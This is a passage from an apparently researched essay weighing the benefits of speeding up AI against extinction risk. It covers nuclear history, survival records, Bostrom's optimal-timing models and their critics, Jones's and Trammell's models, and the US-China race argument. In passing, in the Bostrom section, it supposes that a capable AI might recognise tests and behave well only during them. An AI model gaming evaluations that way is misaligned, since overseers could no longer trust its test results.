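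Regulation's share of the blame is harder to determine. In the United States, the cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s. New safety rules arrived while plants were half built, so builders had to redo finished work and pay more interest with each year of delay. The engineer Jack Devanney, in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), blames the rule that radiation doses must be as low as "reasonably achievable". If a plant becomes cheaper to run, its operator can afford more protection, so regulators can consider more protection reasonable, and the saving disappears. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea.

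Other researchers attribute less of the rise in nuclear costs to safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced more than half of the increase at American plants between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that costs also rose in France, where a single state-owned utility built standard designs with the government's full support.

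Historians also dispute what stopped reactor construction in America. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock than utilities had planned for, and they cancelled coal plants too. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argued in *Light Water* (1978) that the industry had moved too fast. Manufacturers had sold reactors far larger than any then running, at prices based more on hope than on experience. If they are right, a slower start might have left the world with more nuclear power.

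Andreessen's own history is less reliable. The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harms justify action before there is proof. Andreessen claims it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution.

Still, nuclear power is good evidence that caution can cause deaths that nobody counts. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, accepts Aaronson's account of it and thinks that saving lives from pollution would have justified one or two more Chernobyls. He can make that trade because the harms on both sides are limited. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, and even estimates several times higher are far below the toll from coal. Alexander worries that the harm from a failure of advanced AI might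 have no such limit.

### A clean record and a rare disaster

Alexander explains the worry with a casino game. A gambler with $1,000 can bet any amount on a coin flip, double or nothing, and guesses right 75 percent of the time. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything every time gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five flips, but it also leaves a 76 percent chance of being broke by then. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets, the gambler should stake half of their money each time. Alexander thinks science and technology are a bet this good, and that society mostly recovered from its losses because it had never staked everything, as it does when it builds a technology that could destroy the world.

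Taken literally, the Kelly criterion forbids any chance of total ruin, but Alexander doesn't go that far. He concedes that the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a super-germ, and he finds a world that never tries to build AI depressing. So he needs to know how large the risk is, and the historical record is a poor way to measure it.

Suppose there have been 100 major inventions and none of them killed everyone. The rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will at 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. The risk could be higher and still fit this record. If each invention had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all 100 about 5 percent of the time, so 3 percent is roughly the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 80 million lives, roughly as many as died in the Second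 World War.

Both calculations treat inventions as alike and independent, like coin flips. But a bicycle could never have killed everyone, so its safety record is no evidence about a technology that could. The telephone, the computer and the internet grew out of one another, so they hardly count as three separate trials. If only five inventions had ever been powerful enough to threaten everyone, the same method could not rule out a risk of 45 percent for each. That is no reason to think the risk is close to 45 percent, because five cases are too few to tell.

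A rule can also be right nearly always and still be useless when it matters. Zvi's *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's example of a security guard at a pillow shop who learns that every noise in the night is the wind. He is right for years, but the owners are paying him for the one night when the noise is a burglar, and his record makes him less likely to get up and look.

### Nobody could have recorded an extinction

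The record also could not have included human extinction, because no one would be left to observe it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call the resulting gap in the evidence the *anthropic shadow*. Suppose 1,000 young planets each have a 50 percent chance of a huge catastrophe, and 500 of them have one. Observers later evolve on all 500 planets that escape, but on only 50 of the 500 that do not. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9 percent, have a catastrophe in their past, so observers who estimated the risk from such records would put it at 9 percent instead of 50. If the catastrophe never leaves survivors, every observer finds a clean record, however high the risk was.

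In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas denies that this biases estimates of risk. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe a hit, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, because survival was far more likely if they did. Similarly, if each of 100 inventions had carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 0.6 percent chance of surviving them all. Its survival is therefore evidence against a risk that high.

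Thomas seems to be right that survival is evidence, but mainly against large risks. If each of the 100 inventions had carried a 1 percent risk, humanity would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. At 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 90 percent. So even on the critics' view, a clean record does little to distinguish a negligible risk from one too high for airline passengers to accept.

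### Inventions that did harm, and inventions that rules made safe

Survivors can at least study the disasters that fell short of extinction. The work of the American engineer Thomas Midgley led to two of them. In 1921 he discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Workers at the plants that made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and several places banned leaded petrol, but a government committee then found no good grounds for a ban. Motorists burned it for most of the century, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points because of childhood exposure.

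Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs were safe in the kitchen, but they drifted up and destroyed ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, more than forty years after the invention, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world that had kept using CFCs and found that two-thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065.

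Luck also helped. Industry chose chlorine for its products without considering the ozone layer. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that it could have used bromine instead, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought the result would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s.

Other technologies owe part of their good record to people who slowed them down. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. Doctors elsewhere were giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, very few of them in the United States. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) put the risk of death from flying at one in 13.7 million per passenger boarding, down from one in 350,000 around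 1970. Airlines achieved this under compulsory licensing, inspection and accident investigation, so the safety of air travel is a success of regulation as well as technology.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, interprets the precautionary principle this way. It recommends introducing innovations gradually and updating the rules as people learn, and says the principle is no reason to ban innovations altogether. ITIF expects evolving rules to control AI's risks in much the same way. But rules can evolve only if the first serious failures are small enough to learn from and somebody writes new rules afterwards. The US got leaded petrol in the 1920s because officials saw the warning and did not act on it.

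### Cowen, Alexander and the printing press

The economist Tyler Cowen argues from the example of the printing press rather than from a count of good and bad inventions. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he observes that nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea what they would bring. Printing made the scientific revolution possible. It also spread the works of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen suggests that it played a part in Europe's wars of religion. Yet he says that anyone replaying history would take the press "in a heartbeat".

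Cowen thinks AI's long-run effects are just as unpredictable. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He suspects that people who argue at length about AI talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a civilisation ends than how it holds together. He also thinks Americans have lived through a few unusually calm decades that are ending whatever they do about AI, so they might as well "take the plunge" and get some benefit from the upheaval.

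The people who judge printing a success live nearly six centuries later and inherited its benefits. A German villager in 1640, two decades into a war that killed millions, might have judged it differently. Even if Europe was better off with the press, it might not have gained from getting it faster. Cowen is also inconsistent in saying that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of such technologies while expecting AI's good effects to considerably outweigh the bad. One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that some failures are predictable anyway. Engineers may not know how nuclear power will affect society in a century, but they can still know that a particular reactor design could melt down.

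Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it will do. Putting human extinction on a list of a hundred things the aliens might want, alongside trade, uranium and converts, wouldn't make its chance 1 percent, because the items aren't equally likely and the possibilities could be divided up differently.

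A defender of Cowen might argue that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which gives a base rate of zero. Alexander answers with a base rate of 100 percent. By his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor has always died out. This overstates the fossil evidence, since some of these species lived side by side for a long time and nobody knows why most of them died out. Still, it shows that the base rate depends on which class of past events AI is compared with. The founders of effective accelerationism use the same history to argue for acceleration. They write that higher intelligence would never have emerged if each ancestral species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots, which is true, but those ancestral species died out.

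Alexander's advice is weaker than his criticism. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But this treats true and false as a list of two possibilities, and he has just explained why the number of items on a list doesn't determine how likely each one is. His estimate of a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular, which is what he says Cowen should do.

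Cowen answered the same week, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), and called Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored both his main point, that AI is coming anyway, and the danger of China getting ahead. He also thought Alexander had left out Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed how little central planners can know, and "Knightian uncertainty", where nobody can assign probabilities. He argued that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

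The reply is partly fair, because Cowen's essay did say that standing still was not an option, and Alexander's three reconstructions leave that out. But it concedes much of the argument from history. If AI is coming anyway, or if China would otherwise build it first, those would be reasons to go ahead even if the printing press had been a disaster. Knightian uncertainty doesn't obviously favour boldness. One standard rule for choosing without probabilities is to pick the option with the least bad worst outcome, which usually leads to caution. Under that rule, Cowen would have to show that the worst outcome of slowing down is at least as bad as the worst outcome of going ahead.

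The economist John Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, started from similar doubts but reached the opposite conclusion. He finds the apocalyptic scenarios unconvincing, but he has also seen no convincing argument that they can't happen, or that AI would reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, enough to offset its own. He would therefore prefer to slow development down "if possible", though Cowen says it isn't possible.

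## Does the cost of delay outweigh the risk of haste?

Settling the disagreement between Quiggin and Cowen requires comparing the deaths that faster AI might prevent with the deaths it might cause. Bostrom tried this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper surprised many of his readers, because for two decades he had argued that preventing human extinction should come before almost everything else.

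For this paper he set that argument aside and adopted a *person-affecting view*, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. He left the *impersonal* view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for another paper that he says he may never write.

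### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, he supposes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

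(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the bar would be 33 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misread because the model's only alternative is never building superintelligence. A patient who would accept terrible odds if an operation were available only today might still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon. Bostrom told critics of the figure that he had never meant to call such a risk acceptable, and that the rest of the paper adds what this model leaves out.

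### How long to wait

The next model lets people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. It needs four quantities:

- m0 is the *background hazard*, here the yearly chance that a person dies of something other than AI. With 40 years left on average, it is 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the same chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
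- k is the rate at which safety research reduces p each year.

Waiting one more year lowers the AI risk by k × p. But a fraction m0 of people die during the year, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p at the long life. Against that loss, people also get to live the extra year before the launch, which is worth m1 as a share of the 1,400-year prize. Waiting therefore pays as long as

k × p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1.

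Solving for p gives the risk at which to stop waiting and launch:

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

The formula in Bostrom's appendix for the best launch date amounts to the same rule. With k = 0.1, the bar is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. The first year of waiting then removes about 5 percentage points of AI risk and loses a little over 1 point to ordinary deaths, so waiting is worthwhile. The net gain shrinks every year, and after about nine and a half years the risk reaches 19 percent and waiting no longer helps. (His table gives 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10 percent a year, which is slightly faster.) Waiting this long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

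The model overstates how many people will die in the near term. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. His model gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying every year, about three times that rate. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years but the wrong timing, since most people alive today are young and will face little risk for decades. The true rate for this group will rise as they age. With 1 percent as a rough figure for the next twenty years, the same formula gives a bar of about 8 percent and a wait of nearly 18 years. The short delays in the paper therefore result partly from its assumption of a constant death rate.

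The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If research makes AI safe very quickly, nobody needs to wait long. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless and people might as well launch AI while they are alive to benefit.

### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table shows how long people should wait if the starting risk is 50 percent, depending on the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

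| Assumptions | None | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every future year counts equally | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | Never launch | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Same discount, and life after AI is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Same again, and extra years are worth less and less | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

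Discounting makes the biggest difference. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, while 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice an ordinary remaining life, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Someone who thinks a 50 percent risk can never be reduced would therefore refuse to launch at all, but would launch if life after AI were twice as good.

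The last row accounts for most people's unwillingness to flip a coin that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. Bostrom took his figure for this reluctance from studies of how people value their health. Someone that cautious would take the bet only if the chance of winning were above about 60 percent.

One entry in his table of undiscounted results is wrong. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31. The mistake doesn't affect his general conclusions.

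People's interests conflict in ways these averages don't show. In the worked example, with k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, a patient with five years to live has a bar of 66 percent and should want to launch today, while a young person with sixty years left has a bar of 14 percent and should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that a *prioritarian*, someone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, should side more with the patient. The poor should also be more willing than the rich to risk a launch because they have less to lose. People in poor countries are younger on average, which might have made them more willing to wait, but Bostrom thinks they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

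A prioritarian could also reach the opposite conclusion. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom answers that people undervalue a long life because they picture it with the illnesses of old age, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

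### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice comes from dropping the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He reasons that before AGI exists, safety researchers can work only on weaker systems, and progress is moderate. Once developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects a "safety windfall" at this stage. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for nearly four months, then by 25 percent over the following year, and more slowly after that. Almost half of the risk disappears in the first 16 months.

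Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, and ordinary safety research would reduce that risk by 10 percent a year. If developers took the five years and launched without a pause, the risk would be about 12 percent. If they could somehow get AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months, they would launch more than three years sooner with a risk of about 10 percent. The fast route is both quicker and safer, which is what Bostrom means by "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the developers hurried and then skipped the pause, the risk would be 20 percent.

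His advice to hurry therefore depends on people being able to stop later, when the pressure to deploy will probably be strongest. It also depends on the windfall, which he supports with reasons but no measurements. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 rests on similar reasoning. Both men could be wrong if a more capable system is harder to study, for example because it recognises tests and behaves well during them.

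Nobody needs to fix the length of the pause in advance. In another version of the model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but researchers can test it repeatedly. A system with a 30 percent risk, for example, fails each test 30 percent of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15 percent to under 12. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will let the results change their plans.

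He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military programmes with little public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and the authorities who enforce it could acquire dangerous powers. He worries least about a pause in which a developer ahead of its rivals uses some of its lead to work on safety, since such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he wrote in early 2026 that any such lead was a few months. He thinks rival countries might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors to check that the data centres are idle.

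Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, including government efforts to speed AI up. He notes that the models leave out future generations, that nobody can directly set the launch date, and that an attempt to change it will have other effects. Unlike his calculations, his arguments against pauses are plausible stories without probabilities, and he could have written a similar list of ways in which hurrying might go wrong.

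### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Several writers, including Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom replaces this with the heart patient because a roulette player is safe until he picks up the gun, whereas everyone alive is already going to die. He is right that going without superintelligence means losing lives, and the roulette comparison hides this. But each comparison largely settles the question before anyone has looked at AI, because nobody should play Russian roulette and a dying patient should usually accept the operation.

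Surgery is an odd reference class for something nobody has done before. Surgeons know from records of hundreds of thousands of operations that about 2 percent of heart bypass patients in the United States die during the operation or soon after it. Russian roulette players also know their odds of dying, which are one in six with a single bullet. Nobody has such a figure for superintelligence, so Bostrom lists seven possible levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent and lets the reader choose. By Yudkowsky's test, surgery is an analogy, so it can't supply the missing figure.

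The patient also differs from humanity in ways that favour a quick operation. He has only months to live, while the average person has 40 years and could reasonably wait for a better surgeon. If he dies during the operation, his family survives and the surgeon learns something for the next patient. Although every person is mortal, humanity as a whole has no fatal illness, because new people keep being born. The comparison works only for someone who already holds the person-affecting view.

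The early history of heart transplants is perhaps a better guide than routine bypass surgery. Christiaan Barnard performed the first in December 1967, and his patient lived for 18 days. Surgeons around the world transplanted more than 100 hearts in 1968, and most of the patients died within months. Nearly every hospital then stopped. A few teams, notably Norman Shumway's at Stanford, kept working on rejection, and the operation became common in the 1980s after a better drug to prevent it became available. This partly supports Bostrom's advice to acquire the ability first and pause before using it widely. But the surgeons paused because they had seen individual patients die, and a failed launch of superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

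### Consent and what people want

A surgeon must also get the patient's permission, and the mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the most momentous step in human history. He doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

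Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people. Bostrom helped found the school of thought that gives them great weight, and Häggström thinks it reckless to publish this calculation first and leave the one that includes them for later. He says Bostrom can answer critics of the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one view, while politicians and company leaders take it as advice. Häggström was especially worried that Amodei would read the paper and feel encouraged to press ahead. Amodei has since called for a slower pace, so on that point things have gone better than Häggström feared.

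Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. If an average person were asked what risk of extinction in 2030 would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, he expects they would rudely dismiss the question rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent. He calls it paternalism to insist that people would want the gamble if they thought clearly, and a poor kind of paternalism when the gamble carries a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. The 95 percent comes from an extreme case in the paper, in which safety never improves and people value distant years as much as the present one, but his objection applies just as well to a risk of 19 percent.

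The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related criticism when Bostrom posted the paper online. He said that it treats the operation as a decision for a planner who adds up years of life, and leaves out the patient's own wishes, such as that his children be happy or that the world not end. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it useful to ask how different people might try to influence it. He also argues in the paper that love for family can favor either waiting or hurrying, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

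This is a fair answer about living relatives but not about the end of the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that existing people care about what happens after they die. He thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all then lived out happy lives. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his considered opinion. He includes it in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics lets several theories vote, and he wanted to know how this one would vote. He also thinks governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. That is surely true, but Habryka asked only that future people count for something.

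One reader tested the effect of letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the worked example, this extends the best wait from nine and a half years to about twenty and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 7. A modest concern for later generations therefore makes the launch much safer, because near the best launch date, a few more years of delay do little harm to people alive today.

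Another reader noticed that the model makes no distinction between a 50 percent chance that everyone dies and the certainty that half of all people die, because the present population loses the same expected number of years in both cases. Yet most people would find it monstrous to kill four billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. And if future generations matter at all, the gamble is worse, because it might leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that picking out people to kill may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. He is probably right, but then adding up years of life leaves out something important about the choice.

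The forum post *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* mentions another omission: outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by one's political enemies. The now-or-never model assigns a failed launch a value of zero. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the good years would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

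### Barnett's case for the living

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's essay on inevitable technology, thinks Bostrom's view is, if anything, too cautious. He wants policy to benefit the billions of people who are alive or soon will be. He argues that if the future could contain more than 10²³ people, any theory that gives each of them real weight makes the interests of everyone now alive negligible. He calls this position a "ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

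He also denies that most people share it. Birth rates are falling around the world, households save little for distant descendants, and voters have chosen cheap fuel over a stable climate. He cites a study in which the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only 23 percent said the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two, as anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should say.

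The same study also supports the other side. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, the share rose to 50 percent. When they told people that humanity would otherwise go on to have a wonderful future, it rose to 77 percent. Accelerationists promise such a future if AI goes well, so people who believe that promise may also be the least willing to risk losing it.

Barnett regards a forced delay as a harm, not just a missed benefit. If a gunman stopped a surgeon from operating and the patient died, we would blame the gunman, and Barnett thinks a government that halts medical progress is similarly to blame. A critic replied that we don't blame a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Barnett's distinction between preventing help and declining to give it is reasonable, but a government may also stop a surgeon whose operation endangers everyone else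 in the building. Whether a pause on AI is justified for the same reason depends on how dangerous AI is. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

There are also many positions between his view and the one he attacks. For example, a person can care about their grandchildren's grandchildren without thinking that the interests of 10²³ future people should decide every question.

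### Models that count future people

The best-known impersonal argument is Bostrom's own in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which puts reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) ahead of speed. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

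If the future could last T years, a delay of D years is worthwhile when it reduces existential risk by more than D/T. For a delay of ten years and a future of a billion years, that threshold is one in 100 million. The argument assumes that delay makes humanity safer overall. Delay could increase the total risk if people face other dangers in the meantime that superintelligence would have removed.

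Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two dangers against each other. In the notation of the worked example, let h be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Humanity's chance of coming through both dangers is greatest if it launches when the AI risk has fallen to

p = h / (h + k).

This is almost Bostrom's rule, except that the yearly chance of human extinction replaces the yearly chance of a person's death. If h is 0.1 percent and k is again 0.1, the bar is 1 percent instead of 19, and a starting risk of 50 percent means waiting 39 years. If h is 1 percent, the bar is 9 percent and the wait is 17 years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

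The answer now depends on how h compares with the rate at which AI becomes safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is much more dangerous than everything else combined, and to increase it otherwise. It adds that AI risk need not fall with time, since a war or a sudden surplus of computing power could raise it. If AI gets no safer while people wait, k is zero and immediate launch is best under the formula, even for someone who cares only about the distant future.

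### Growing out of danger

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell developed the idea of a "time of perils" into a fuller model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They find two reasons why faster progress across all technology might make humanity safer in the long run. People would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. They would also get rich sooner, and richer people give up more consumption for safety, because another year of life becomes more valuable to them than another purchase. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

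Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Humanity then has a 61 percent chance of surviving it. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts only 50 years, the chance rises to 78 percent.

Moving faster brings this gain only if the danger comes from *having* certain technologies, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from *developing* them, as with a risky experiment, moving twice as fast means running twice as many experiments a year. The yearly risk doubles to 1 percent, and the chance of survival returns to 61 percent. If hurried experiments are also more dangerous, so that the yearly risk triples to 1.5 percent, the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. The result also reverses if growing wealth does not lead to more spending on safety, whether because people don't want it or governments fail to provide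 it.

The main fear about superintelligence is about the danger of creating it, which moving faster doesn't reduce. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also model all technologies speeding up together, including those that protect people. Accelerating AI alone could bring the danger sooner without speeding up the protections.

### Jones's dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the wealth AI could create against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains. Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption.

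Society should keep AI running as long as the growth rate is higher than the extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. At the start, the growth rate is 10 percent and the product is 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent, so the AI stays on. But as people get richer they have more to lose, so the value of a year of life rises until the two sides are equal.

In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on how much well-being people gain from extra income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, but humanity would have a one in three chance of dying out along the way. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57 percent and an extinction risk of about 4 percent. Economists have defended both assumptions,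 so the model can justify either a reckless policy or a cautious one. In the cautious version, even unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, so it could not justify a single gamble with more than a one in seven chance of extinction.

Jones's answer changes again if AI also cures diseases. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life lose their value much more slowly, and they are also what people would lose in an extinction. Counting only years of life, an AI that doubled everyone's remaining lifespan could justify an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. Even cautious people in Jones's model therefore accept far more risk for longer lives than for higher incomes.

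The case for accepting a large risk thus depends mainly on medical advances, and on superintelligence being the only way to get them soon. Bostrom accepts that if people could expect other research to slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive today would still be there to benefit. Readers complained that the paper, despite its many tables, never estimates how likely such progress is. He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late.

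## Does rivalry with China leave no choice but to race?

In their calculations, Bostrom and Jones treat humanity as a single decision-maker that can wait as long as waiting is beneficial. But several countries and companies are building AI, and one that waits can't make the others wait. The *race argument* is that a country or company must not slow down, because a rival would then get ahead.

### The argument as its supporters make it

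Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, citing the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the whole war killed 292 coalition troops and, by Aschenbrenner's count, 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He expects automated researchers to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. The leading country might even be able to find a rival's submarines and disable its nuclear weapons. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI improves itself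 very quickly.

The Gulf War is a weaker illustration than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better weapons alone don't explain the result. Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly, and advanced weapons made such mistakes fatal. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, unlike China.

Aschenbrenner thinks China can compete because it makes adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal the rest from poorly guarded American laboratories. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence and a robot army could never be overthrown. He also expects any treaty to collapse because, if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, either side could win by cheating. By contrast, when the superpowers cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few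 more would have gained little.

But he wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can give up some of its lead to work on safety, for example by stopping for six months at a critical moment. He thinks this would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules.

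American officials make a shorter argument. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a "race to achieve global dominance" that will bring the winner economic and military benefits. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He went further in September, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A few days later, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the industry's warnings "a hoax", according to Garekar.

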